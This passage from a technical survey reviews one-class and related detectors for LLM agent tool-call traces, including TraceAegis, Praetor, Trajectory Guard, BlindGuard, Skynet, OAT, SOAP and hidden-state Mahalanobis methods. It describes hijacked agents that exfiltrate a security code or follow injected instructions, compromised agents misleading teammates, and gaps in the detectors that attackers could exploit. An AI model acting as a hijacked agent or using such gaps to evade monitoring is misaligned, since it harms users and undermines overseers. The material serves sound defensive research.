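Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceAegis-Bench, from the clinic agent and an agent that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. It has 1,300 benign traces and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half the abnormal traces have an unfamiliar order of calls, caused by requests outside the agent's purpose or by malicious tool results. The others are meant to keep a familiar order but include a step that doesn't follow logically, such as recommending psychiatry for back pain. Many of these would be mistakes rather than attacks in real life.

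TraceAegis tests its method with five language models and compares it with asking each model directly whether a trace is abnormal. The table gives F1 scores for three of the models.

| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Procurement, model alone | Procurement, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
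| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |

The paper's main results are F1 scores of about 0.96 and 0.93. The introduction attributes the higher score to procurement, but the detailed results show that it came from the clinic. TraceAegis beat the plain model in every case, though its performance varied a lot with the model it used.

The reported precision, recall and accuracy together imply that the test used about 300 benign traces in each scenario, so about half the test runs were abnormal. They also imply that the false-positive rate with DeepSeek-V3 was about 3% for the clinic and 7% for procurement. If only 2% of runs were abnormal, precision would fall from the paper's 97% to about 37% for the clinic, and from 93% to about 21% for procurement.

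Liu and colleagues removed the method's parts one at a time in the clinic scenario to see which mattered. Without the levels and units, F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3, and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. The language model then had to write rules for whole runs, and in one example it mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single confused pattern. Removing the behavioural rules lowered F1 less, to 0.908 and 0.892 respectively.

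The second result is odd because the DeepSeek-V3 version without rules still found 275 of the 300 abnormal traces, so it must have found at least 125 of the 150 that were supposed to have a familiar order. Either it still checked content in some other way, or those traces also differed in structure. The latter is plausible, since they averaged 6.6 calls, compared with 4.7 for benign traces. A detector that only counted calls might have done reasonably well on this benchmark, but Liu and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

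The company test used a technology firm's agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. Its normal workflow has five stages, and the last two are a runtime check and a report. In one attack, a hidden payload in a repository's configuration file made the agent write the report before the runtime check. In another, the attackers replaced a link to code with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 such path anomalies, or 94.3%. Liu and colleagues call this figure accuracy, but it is a detection rate. Without a false-positive rate from the same test, it is hard to say how useful the detector was to the firm.

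### Which labels TraceAegis uses

TraceAegis derives all its levels, units and rules from normal traces, and abnormal traces appear only in the evaluation. The prompts need the scenario's name and terminology, but nobody has to write a template or label an attack. The method therefore doesn't fit the label "supervised" well, although *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* classifies it that way.

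TraceAegis needs traces known to be normal. For the benchmark, the researchers ensured this by writing ordinary tasks for the agents. TraceAegis is therefore a one-class detector trained on verified benign data, as this reference defines those terms. However, Liu and colleagues don't say how they developed their prompts, and trying out prompts on abnormal traces would have been a form of tuning.

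### Praetor: order and arguments together

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, a firewall that checks each tool call against an automaton before letting it through. Praetor builds the automaton from verified benign traces and attaches argument limits to every transition.

Each state consists of the current tool and the three tools before it. A customer-service agent with 15 tools could have up to 15⁴ = 50,625 such states, but the benign traces produced only 450, with 620 transitions between them. Praetor deletes states with fewer than three recorded outgoing transitions because they provide too little data to set reliable limits.

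The limits, which Dang calls guards, depend on the type of argument:

- A number must fall within the range seen in benign traces, plus a margin. If past refunds ranged from £20 to £80 and the margin is 10%, the guard accepts £18 to £88.
- Free text must be close in meaning to past values. Praetor converts each past value to a vector, finds their centre, and accepts anything no further from the centre than the most distant past value, plus a margin.
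- A value from a fixed set of options must exactly match one in the benign traces. The same rule applies to arguments that the operator marks as sensitive, such as file paths.

Each transition has its own limits, so the same tool can have a tight limit at one point in a workflow and a loose one at another. If a call fails either check, Praetor blocks it and returns an error message, and the automaton stays in its current state so the agent can try something else.

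Dang tested Praetor on scenarios from Agent Security Bench, with 1,000 attempts for each of five attack types in each scenario. In three structured workflows (customer service, operating-system automation and database administration), attacks succeeded 79.0% of the time without a firewall, 12.8% with Aegis and 2.2% with Praetor. Aegis is a scanner that checks for known attack patterns and unusual event frequencies but doesn't track the order of calls. Adding two open-ended scenarios raised Praetor's average to 5.6%, but that average isn't directly comparable with the Aegis figure, which covers only the structured workflows.

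Abbasi and colleagues point out in their audit that the benign traces came from a different benchmark, ToolBench, which may have made some attacks easy to block. In the customer-service scenario, 42% of blocked attempts to steal data over several steps ended in a tool that never occurred in the benign traces, so a plain list of known tools would have stopped them too. In operating-system automation, which has 45 tools, only 15% ended in such a tool. The other 85% used familiar tools in an unfamiliar order, which the automaton detected but a list of known tools would have missed.

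The guards also helped stop attacks. Dang attached data-theft actions to the beginnings of benign runs to make 1,000 test sequences. Only 14 followed a permitted order from start to finish, and the guards blocked all 14. Switching off the free-text guard raised the success rate of tool-poisoning attacks from 3.0% to 18.5%.

Praetor's memory length involves the same trade-off as the support example. Dang wrote 200 attacks that begin with three normal calls and then do something malicious. All of them succeeded when each state recorded only one earlier tool, 45% succeeded when it recorded two, and none succeeded when it recorded three. Recording more than three made legitimate tasks fail more often, with failure rates of 3.2% for four tools and 7.1% for five. Dang uses these results to justify a memory of three, so attack data may have influenced that setting even though the automaton contains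 only benign behaviour.

At the default setting, Praetor caused 2 of 100 held-out benign tasks to fail. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. About two-thirds of the wrongly blocked calls belonged to rare sequences of tools. When Dang increased the number of traces from 500 to 5,000, the failure rate fell to 0.2%. Attacks then succeeded 2.6% of the time, so permitting more sequences did not make attacks much easier.

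Praetor takes a median of 2.2 milliseconds per call and spends most of that time converting text arguments into vectors. Looking up a transition takes almost no time, however many states the automaton has. TraceAegis, by contrast, needs a language model for its semantic check.

Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations and found that only Dang's included attackers who adapt to the detector. An attacker who had seen 90% of the benign training traces succeeded 0.8% of the time. The main remaining weakness is that an attacker can cause harm through calls whose order and arguments both resemble past benign behaviour.

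### Structured and open-ended work

Praetor did much worse in the two open-ended scenarios. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research agent. The 2.0% failure rate on benign tasks was measured on the customer-service agent, so it doesn't show how often Praetor would interrupt legitimate research.

The difficulty depends in large part on the number of normal paths. The customer-service automaton allows an average of 1.8 of the 15 tools at each step. Dang counts 142 permitted paths, compared with 759,375 possible sequences of five calls. A few hundred benign runs can cover most of what this agent does.

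Suppose instead that ten of the 15 tools are reasonable at every step. There are then 100,000 normal sequences of five calls, and 1,000 training runs can cover at most 1% of them. A detector that accepts only sequences from its training runs would reject nearly every new run. If it instead checked each call only against the previous one, it would soon learn all the normal transitions, but it would permit two-thirds of the tools at every step, including most of those an attacker might need.

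Open-ended requests allow more sequences of tool calls because they leave the choice of steps to the agent. "Refund order 4417" leads to a lookup, a refund and an email. "Sort out this customer's complaint" might lead to a refund, a search of the returns policy, a message to the courier or a question for a colleague, and each result affects what the agent should do next. An unexpected email is weak evidence of a hijack here, since the agent often sends unexpected emails for good reasons. A larger training set makes the detector's estimates more accurate but doesn't make the agent more predictable.

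Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, reports a similar divide from 656 runs of agents based on Claude Sonnet, Opus and Haiku. Its detector compared the number, order and variety of tool calls with a baseline of clean runs. It had 100% precision on well-defined tasks, but the signal was unreliable on vague ones. About 30% of the misaligned runs looked completely normal until Datadog compared their outputs with those of other runs.

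This practitioner's result comes from a short conference summary that omits how many runs misbehaved, how the company defined a vague task and how it set the threshold. A detector with perfect precision can also miss many attacks, as the 30% figure illustrates. Still, the result comes from a different team with a different detector, and it agrees with Dang's finding that structure matters.

A defender can make an agent more predictable by giving each type of task its own automaton, provided that the untrusted content the agent reads doesn't determine which one applies. Recording broad categories such as "read" and "write" instead of individual tools also reduces the number of paths, but it would make a refund look like any other write. A defender could also let a research agent search and read in any order, and require a familiar sequence only before it pays, deletes or sends something. Dang's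 customer-service automaton already restricts its most sensitive tool in this way, since only 3 of its 142 paths end in reading the database.

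## Learning a numerical representation of whole agent runs

An automaton treats two tool calls as either the same or different, so it cannot represent how similar emailing a customer is to messaging one. A learned representation turns each run into a vector and places runs with similar content close together. A detector can then compare runs that differ in length, wording and order, which might help with open-ended work, where exact sequences rarely repeat. But training determines which runs count as similar, and most of the systems below train on more than unmodified benign runs.

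### From steps to vectors

One way to turn a step into a vector is to pass its text through a pre-trained sentence encoder, a network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Abbasi and colleagues do this in their reimplementation of DriftNet, a supervised detector, encoding each step's tool name, arguments and result together as one text. A tool that was not in the detector's training data still gets a usable vector, because the encoder can process its name like any other words.

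The hijacked email run becomes three vectors, x₁ for the fetch, x₂ for the search and x₃ for the email. Averaging them would discard their order and dilute the effect of a single bad step. A recurrent network instead processes the steps one at a time and updates a memory vector, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), so the final memory depends on their order. The DriftNet reimplementation uses a transformer, which compares all the steps with each other and can link the email directly to the search, however many steps lie between them.

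A graph suits runs in which several agents work together or later steps reuse earlier results. Steps or agents become nodes, and edges record relations such as "came after" or "used the output of". A graph neural network then combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours. In the email run, an edge from the fetched messages to the search for a security code would record that the messages prompted the search.

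Each of these encoders needs a training objective. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct benign runs accurately. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give matching examples similar representations and non-matching examples different ones. Benign runs supply the matching examples, but the researcher has to find or make the non-matching ones, and that choice introduces assumptions about what attacks look like.

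### Trajectory Guard: does the plan fit the task?

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, combines both objectives. One part of the network turns the user's task into 128 numbers. The other is a recurrent autoencoder that compresses the agent's list of steps into another 128 numbers and then rebuilds the list. The contrastive loss for a task t, its own plan p and a different task's plan p′ has the form

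max(0, d(t, p) − d(t, p′) + 1)

where d is distance. It falls to zero once the wrong plan is at least one unit farther from the task than the right one. The total loss adds half the reconstruction error. A run should therefore look suspicious if its plan is far from its task or if the decoder rebuilds it badly.

Training used 5,752 benign runs in batches of 16. For each task, the other 15 plans in the batch served as incorrect matches, although they were benign too. This trains the network to detect a plan for a completely different task, but a hijacked agent often does most of its assigned task and adds a step or two.

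At the next stage, Advani created synthetic anomalies by having GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into good runs. In one telecoms example, the plan was to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and move a business landline. GPT-5 added a search for new applications and a check for tower maintenance, which are irrelevant but harmless. Altered runs made up half of the validation set, which Advani used to tune the model, decide when to stop training and choose the threshold with the best F1.

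The main test set had 1,000 good runs and 836 that GPT-5 had altered in the same way. The table also includes a trivial detector that flags every run.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| One-class SVM | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as a judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
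| Flagging every run | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The one-class SVM and isolation forest did worse than flagging everything, and their precision was about what random alarms would give. These baselines received only the average of each run's step vectors, so the test shows mainly that averaging hides one to three odd steps. It doesn't show how they would do with better measurements, so it doesn't fully support Advani's conclusion that standard methods are ineffective for this problem.

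The version of Trajectory Guard closest to a one-class detector was trained only to reconstruct good runs, without mismatched pairs. It reached an F1 of 0.75 on the balanced validation set, where flagging every run would score 0.67. Training with the contrastive loss alone gave 0.82, and training with both losses gave 0.92. Most of the gain over a trivial detector therefore depends on the mismatched pairs.

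Trajectory Guard also flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failure logs from Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents. Neither set included benign runs, so a detector that flagged every run from an unfamiliar source would have done just as well. For the two sources used in training, the reported precision and recall imply false-positive rates of about 4% and 9%. If 2% of runs were anomalous, a little over a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

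Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity, because GPT-5 generated the anomalies for tuning and testing by the same process. The model also does worse on long runs, with F1 falling from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten. The 128 numbers that represent a run can hold only limited information, so the decoder rebuilds even the valid steps of a long run badly. However, the model takes only 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, compared with more than half a second for the language-model judges.

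### BlindGuard: the odd agent out

BlindGuard looks for compromised agents within a team. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, several agents answer a question over three rounds and see some of each other's answers. An attacker controls three of them and tries to mislead the rest. BlindGuard scores every agent and cuts the communication links of those with the highest scores.

A sentence encoder turns agent i's response into a vector xᵢ, and a small trained network g combines it with two averages:

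zᵢ = g(xᵢ, average of the neighbours' responses, average of all responses)

The averages matter because a few compromised agents can agree with each other, and so look normal when compared with their neighbours, while differing from the team as a whole. The anomaly score is the negative of the average cosine similarity between zᵢ and every agent's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

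This score compares an agent with its current teammates rather than with past behaviour, so the honest agents would look unusual if an attacker controlled most of the team. The unattacked runs serve only to train g.

The table compares BlindGuard with G-Safeguard, a supervised detector trained on labelled compromised agents. The agents run on GPT-4o mini, and the figures are averages over four communication layouts (chain, tree, star and random).

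| Attack | AUROC, BlindGuard | AUROC, G-Safeguard | Attack success, no defence | With BlindGuard | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, commonsense questions | 0.79 | 1.00 | 42% | 25% | 19% |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 0.85 | 0.99 | 38% | 22% | 18% |
| Prompt injection, school maths | 0.69 | 0.99 | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Tool attack | 0.86 | 1.00 | 44% | 15% | 7% |
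| Memory attack, poisoned documents | 0.83 | 1.00 | 23% | 8% | 4% |
| Memory attack, commonsense questions | 0.75 | 0.95 | 25% | 8% | 5% |

BlindGuard reduced every kind of attack, but G-Safeguard ranked the agents much better whenever it had trained on the attacks being tested. General-purpose graph anomaly detectors also matched or beat BlindGuard in two cases, with PREM averaging 0.89 on tool attacks and DOMINANT averaging 0.69 on school maths.

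BlindGuard did better than G-Safeguard, however, on an attack type that G-Safeguard hadn't been trained on. When G-Safeguard was trained on prompt injection and tested on memory attacks, its average AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.76 for BlindGuard. This supports the case for learning from normal behaviour, though it covers only one pair of attack types on one question set.

BlindGuard also always flagged three agents, the exact number compromised in every attack, which an operator wouldn't know. When it used a fixed score threshold instead, memory attacks on commonsense questions succeeded 15% to 16% of the time in the star and random layouts, up from about 9%. The other results changed by at most five percentage points.

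### What artificial anomalies assume

BlindGuard makes its pseudo-anomalies by adding random noise to the vectors of normal responses, with a setting α for the size of the change. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so the cosine similarity between a response and its altered copy is close to

1 / √(1 + α²)

That is 0.9996 for α = 0.03, about 0.78 for α = 0.8 and about 0.10 for α = 10. At α = 0.03, the network has to separate artificial responses from practically identical normal ones. At α = 10, almost any real attack would be closer to the normal responses than to the artificial ones.

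Miao and colleagues tried several values of α on commonsense questions with prompt injection, in the random layout. AUROC was 0.52 with α = 0.03, 0.75 with α = 0.8 and 0.63 with α = 10. Comparing the raw sentence vectors without training gave 0.78. Training on pseudo-anomalies of the wrong size was much worse than not training, and even the best of these values didn't help in this layout.

Training raised the average over all four layouts from 0.70 to 0.79 for prompt injection, but only from 0.73 to 0.75 for memory attacks on the same questions. Much of BlindGuard's ability to detect attacks comes from the pre-trained sentence encoder and the comparison with teammates. The chosen value of 0.8 also did best in tests against real attacks, so attack data may have influenced the choice.

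The method also assumes that noise in random directions can stand in for an attack. Random noise shifts each altered response's vector in a different direction, and the result may not correspond to any sentence. Compromised agents write fluent, relevant text and often argue for the same wrong answer, so their vectors can shift in a similar direction. Miao and colleagues describe their noise as "semantics-aware", but its formula draws every direction at random without regard to meaning.

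In one of their examples, a team of agents had to estimate the chance that a pupil would have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard missed malicious agents that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats, for example that substitute teachers often still collect homework. Because its score measures disagreement with the team, it also flagged honest agents that made an extra assumption or laid out the calculation differently.

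Miao and colleagues call their training "attack-agnostic" because it uses no real attacks, but they still had to decide which changes to a normal response count as wrong.

### Skynet: breaking one rule at a time

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes more realistic changes. It represents a run as a graph. Each node is a step, labelled with the agent's role, the kind of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. Edges record the order of steps, delegation between agents, messages and the flow of data. One graph network learns from the labels and another from the shape of the graph.

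Skynet assumes that benign runs follow four rules: agents keep to their roles, data comes from expected sources, work that one agent hands to another gets completed, and retries eventually stop. It makes a harmless variant of each benign run, for instance by reordering independent steps or masking unimportant details. It also makes altered copies that each break one rule, such as by having an agent act outside its role or a step take its data from an unusual source.

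For a benign run, let s⁺ be its similarity to the harmless variant and sₖ its similarity to each altered copy or other run in the batch. Both networks minimise

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)) ]

where τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar wrong examples. This draws harmless variants together and pushes away the copies with broken rules. Skynet then sorts the benign runs into 150 clusters, and a new run's anomaly score is its squared distance to the nearest cluster centre. The many clusters allow for different kinds of normal work.

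Skynet trains on no real attacks and sets its threshold from benign scores, so it is a benign-only detector. But Zhang and colleagues chose the four rules partly because known kinds of attack and failure break them. The detector therefore builds in a strong assumption about what anomalies look like, and it may miss an attack that breaks none of the rules.

They trained it on 4,494 successful runs from household, science and shopping environments, then tested it on anomalies from three other benchmarks. It flagged all 111 runs from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of safety tests, and all 200 from AgentErrorBench, which contains ordinary failures. It caught 82.7% of the 497 unsafe runs in ATBench, a more varied benchmark:

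| Source of the risk in ATBench | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool execution | 25 | 100% |
| Direct prompt injection | 39 | 95% |
| Injected tool descriptions | 52 | 90% |
| Corrupted tool feedback | 44 | 89% |
| Jailbreaks | 61 | 85% |
| Unreliable information | 64 | 81% |
| The agent's own failures | 135 | 76% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 77 | 74% |

None of these types appeared in the detector's training data. Indirect prompt injection, the attack in the email run, was the hardest to catch. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding content checks because such runs most resemble benign ones. The detector raised false alarms on 5 of 562 held-out benign runs (0.89%). With so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%.

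A larger problem is that the benign and anomalous runs came from different benchmarks, as Abbasi and colleagues note in their audit. A detector could do well by recognising the tools and recording style of the training environments and flagging everything else. This would explain the perfect score on AgentErrorBench, which includes mundane problems such as inefficient plans. It can't fully explain the results, because the detector did not flag every run in ATBench. Testing the detector on harmless runs from the same three benchmarks would show how much the result depends on the source of the runs.

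It is also unclear how much the altered copies help. In a separate set of experiments, removing them lowered the detection rate from 94.8% to 90.7%. But the complete system had scored 89.4% on the same data in the main experiment, so two runs of the same method differed by more than the effect of removing the copies. Without the copies, false alarms rose from four benign runs to six (0.71% to 1.07%). Replacing the 150 clusters with a single centre lowered the detection rate much more, to 65.6%.

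### OAT: locating the step where a run failed

One-class learning can also help explain why a run failed. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a system called OAT only on successful runs, then use it to find the faulty steps in runs already known to have failed. They call this unsupervised failure attribution.

An agent can fail without being attacked, for example by misreading a spreadsheet, and a hijacked agent can still complete its task. The agent in the email run wrote a good summary after sending away the security code, so a check of the final answer would count the run as a success. OAT could then learn from it as an example of good behaviour.

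Yeh and colleagues define a failure-contributing step by two conditions. First, the step must contain an error given what came before it, such as a hallucination, a wrong tool call or a failure to deal with a tool's error message. Second, the error must contribute to the run's failure, and the agent must not correct it later. A run can contain several such steps, and fixing only one would not necessarily have prevented the failure.

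OAT represents each step by averaging the hidden states, or internal activations, that a language model computes for it, then compresses the result to 64 numbers. It treats the run as a smooth path through these points and trains a small network to follow the path. The model is a neural controlled differential equation, which in simplified form is

z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(z(v)) dX(v)

Here u runs from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end, X is the smooth path through the observed steps, and z is the model's internal state. The network f determines how z changes as X changes. A linear map turns z into an expected step ĥₜ, and the anomaly score is the squared error, ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖².

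The method can score a run in milliseconds, but as described it couldn't stop an attack in progress. It divides each step's number by the length of the whole run, so the run has to finish before it can be scored.

Yeh and colleagues collected 103 successful and 88 failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, and marked the faulty steps by hand for evaluation. They flagged either the three highest-scoring steps in each run or every step above a conformal threshold, set so that about 20% of steps in successful runs would exceed it.

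| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAT, conformal threshold | 0.443 | 0.484 | 0.435 | 0.629 |
| OAT, top three steps | 0.321 | 0.706 | 0.420 | 0.629 |
| Isolation forest | 0.314 | 0.691 | 0.411 | 0.589 |
| One-class SVM | 0.311 | 0.695 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| GPT-5 with a prompt | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.181 | 0.515 |

OAT did far better than asking GPT-5, but only slightly better than the isolation forest and one-class SVM, which scored each step separately and ignored the order. Most of the useful information was apparently in the individual steps, and modelling the path between them added little.

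On Who&When, which labels the earliest decisive error, OAT's top three steps included that error 45% of the time, compared with 27.5% for GPT-5's answers. OAT first adjusted its step vectors to match the overall statistics of the Who&When runs, without using their labels. Its accuracy is encouraging because the tasks and agents were quite different from those in training. However, a 20% false-alarm rate per step would be far too high for monitoring ordinary runs, though it may be acceptable when someone is already investigating a failure.

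### Learning from failed runs instead

In October 2026, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues reported better results from training on failed runs instead, in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*. Their method, SOAP, learns from runs known to have failed, without labels showing which steps were at fault. Since most steps in a failed run are still ordinary, the training data mainly shows what ordinary steps look like. This resembles fitting a detector to unlabelled data that contains some attacks.

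SOAP finds the main directions in which the step vectors vary and selects a band of them. It gives a high score to any step whose vector extends only a little along the selected directions. SOAP then corrects for what Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call downstream contamination, where the consequences of an error look worse than the error itself. For example, an agent that clicks the wrong link may spend the next ten steps on conspicuous attempts to recover.

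The correction uses the language model's attention, which indicates how strongly each step draws on earlier ones. If S(i) is the original score of step i, the new score is

S(i) + γB(i)

where B(i) is the average score of later steps, weighted by how much they depend on step i. Suppose a wrong click scores 3 and the failed retry after it scores 5. With γ = 0.6, and no other later steps, the click's score becomes 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6, while the retry stays at 5. The click now ranks first.

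The table shows how often each method's top choice was the decisive step. Both methods used the same 9-billion-parameter language model to represent the steps.

| Test set | OAT | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated teams | 16.7% | 47.6% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 10.1% | 34.5% |
| CORRECT-Error | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 15.4% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 18.8% | 23.2% |

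SOAP and OAT differed in more than OAT's lack of failure data, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues give as the reason for its weaker results. SOAP used step labels from a fifth of each dataset to choose its settings, including the band of directions, while OAT used the settings recommended in its own paper. On the generated teams, SOAP reached 39.2% with the chosen band before the attention correction. With all the directions, which requires no choice of band, it reached 12.2%, less than OAT.

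On the hand-built teams, using all the directions still reached 31.0%, about three times OAT's result. So the labels explain very little of SOAP's advantage there, though they explain part of it on another dataset. The results still support the claim that failed runs contain useful information, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

Both methods start from a run that is known to have failed, so neither has to decide whether a run is bad. Their accuracy doesn't indicate how many attacks they would catch or how many benign runs they would flag. They could be more useful after an alarm, when an analyst wants to know where a hijack began. Downstream contamination seems likely in hijacked runs too, because an email to a stranger stands out more than the agent's earlier reading of a poisoned message. Adapting SOAP to find where hijacks began would require a collection of hijacked runs, but nobody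 would need to mark the step where each hijack began.

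## Measuring unusual activity inside the language model

OAT and SOAP have a language model read a recorded run and use the vectors it computes. A defender who hosts the agent's own model can instead use the vectors that model computes while the agent works. These vectors are available before the agent writes its next tool call, so a detector could raise an alarm in time to stop the call. Collecting them also takes little extra computation, because the model computes them anyway.

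Much of the published work in this area uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states. Training a probe to detect injections requires labelled injections, while a one-class detector can be trained on hidden states from benign runs alone.

### From hidden states to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. In a model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per hidden state, a 5,000-token prompt produces about 500 million numbers, so the defender has to choose which to use.

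Detectors commonly use the hidden state at the last token before the agent's reply, because it can draw on everything the model has read. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. In the two models where they compared token positions, the signal was strongest around the start of the reply and weaker once the model had written its tool call.

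The best layer varied widely between models: it was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. Dong and colleagues found these layers by testing which worked best on labelled injections. Someone building a one-class detector doesn't have labelled injections, but could fix a layer in advance or join the hidden states from several layers into one longer vector.

The rest of the procedure is short:

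1. Run the agent on benign tasks and save the chosen vector at every step.
2. Compute the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those vectors.
3. Score each new step by its Mahalanobis distance from μ, the distance that takes into account how the measurements vary together.
4. Raise an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold set on held-out benign runs.

All of this requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an online interface generally don't provide. To test a possible way around this, Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read traces produced by other models and applied the Qwen3-8B probe to the resulting hidden states. The probe detected injections about as well as the probes built for the models that had produced the traces. A one-class detector could use a small open model in the same way, but it would measure unusual activity in that model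 as it reads the trace, rather than activity inside the agent's own model.

### Too many dimensions

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, joined hidden states from six layers and five selections of tokens, which gave 107,520 numbers per step. A covariance matrix for that many variables has about 5.8 billion distinct entries, but their data included roughly 400 clean steps for training.

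With 400 examples, the estimated covariance shows variation in at most 399 directions and exactly zero variation in all the others. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so it can't be computed. Covariance shrinkage solves this by mixing the estimate S with a much simpler matrix:

Σ̂ = (1 − λ)S + λmI

Here m is the average variance of the measurements, and I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally variable and unrelated. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to mI. Suppose m = 1 and λ = 0.1. A direction with no observed variation then gets a variance of 0.1, and a direction with a variance of 50 gets 45.1. A deviation of 1 adds 10 to the squared distance in the first direction and about 0.02 in the second. Li and colleagues used the Ledoit-Wolf method, which chooses λ from the training data alone and so needs no examples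 of attacks.

Shrinkage makes the calculation possible, but the detector in this example would still have estimates of normal variation in only about 400 directions. It would assume the same variance in all the others.

A second problem is that variation in the unaffected measurements can hide an attack, even if the defender knows the covariance perfectly. Suppose a hidden state consists of d independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an injection shifts one of them by 5. This adds about 25 to the squared distance, which over benign steps has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). With 64 measurements, that standard deviation is about 11, and the distance has an AUROC of about 0.91. With 107,520 measurements, the standard deviation is about 464, and the AUROC falls to about 0.52. A supervised probe that had learned which measurement shifts would have an AUROC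 above 0.999 in both cases.

This example exaggerates, because the measurements in a real hidden state are heavily correlated and an injection probably shifts many of them at once. But it shows how a hidden state can contain clear evidence of an injection even when its overall distance from normal looks ordinary.

Principal component analysis can reduce the number of dimensions by keeping only the directions in which the training data vary most. This makes the covariance easier to estimate, but it discards the directions in which benign runs hardly vary, and injections may show up there.

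### Distance against a supervised probe

Li and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads text and images. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark, showing the model the recorded screenshot and the correct earlier actions at each step. In one step of each task they planted an injection as a banner on the screenshot, text in the page's structure or text in a tool result. They tested the detectors on 20 tasks kept out of training, which gave 20 injected steps and about 200 clean steps for each type of injection.

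The table gives AUROCs. The Mahalanobis detector learned only from clean steps, while each probe learned from clean steps and injections of the type it was tested on.

| Location of the added content | Probe, injected against clean steps | Probe, harmless additions against clean steps | Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner on the screenshot | 0.998 | 0.537 | 0.546 |
| Page structure | 0.705 | 0.440 | 0.539 |
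| Tool result | 0.771 | 0.558 | 0.740 |

The paper doesn't say whether the Mahalanobis figures compare clean steps with injections or with harmless additions, such as a notice about scheduled maintenance. This matters most for tool results. If the comparison was with injections, 0.740 means the detector did almost as well as the probe. If it was with harmless notices, the detector tended to score steps containing them as more unusual than clean steps.

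In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues fitted a Mahalanobis detector to each of the five token selections and tested it on injections. AUROC was 0.43 to 0.52 for banners, 0.47 to 0.58 for page structure, and 0.45 to 0.79 for tool results. Distance from clean steps was nearly useless for detecting banners. The pattern is similar to the one in the table, so the table's figures probably concern injections too.

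The banner result is surprising because a one-class detector should detect something as novel as a bright banner. The hidden states contained the necessary information, since a probe that used only the average over the image tokens reached 0.988. The Mahalanobis distance computed from the same tokens reached 0.470. We would expect this gap from the example with 107,520 measurements, although Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

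For tool results, the best of the five selections, which used the first text token after the image, had an AUROC of 0.789, slightly above the probe's 0.771. However, the other four were close to chance, and a defender without attack examples would not have known which to choose.

The probe's score of 0.998 also overstates how well it detects malicious text. When Li and colleagues replaced that text with scrambled letters, the probe distinguished the banners from clean steps just as well. Its AUROC was 0.489 for ranking malicious banners above scrambled ones, and 0.718 for ranking them above banners with harmless instructions, such as an invitation to take a tour of the dashboard. The probe therefore mostly detected banners with writing on them, though it may have been somewhat sensitive to what the writing meant.

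The text injections had a different flaw, which was that a detector could pass the test without detecting anything malicious. A classifier using four simple numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, separated injected from clean steps perfectly, though a live system has no clean version to compare against. Probes trained on text injections ranked harmless additions of similar length above malicious ones most of the time.

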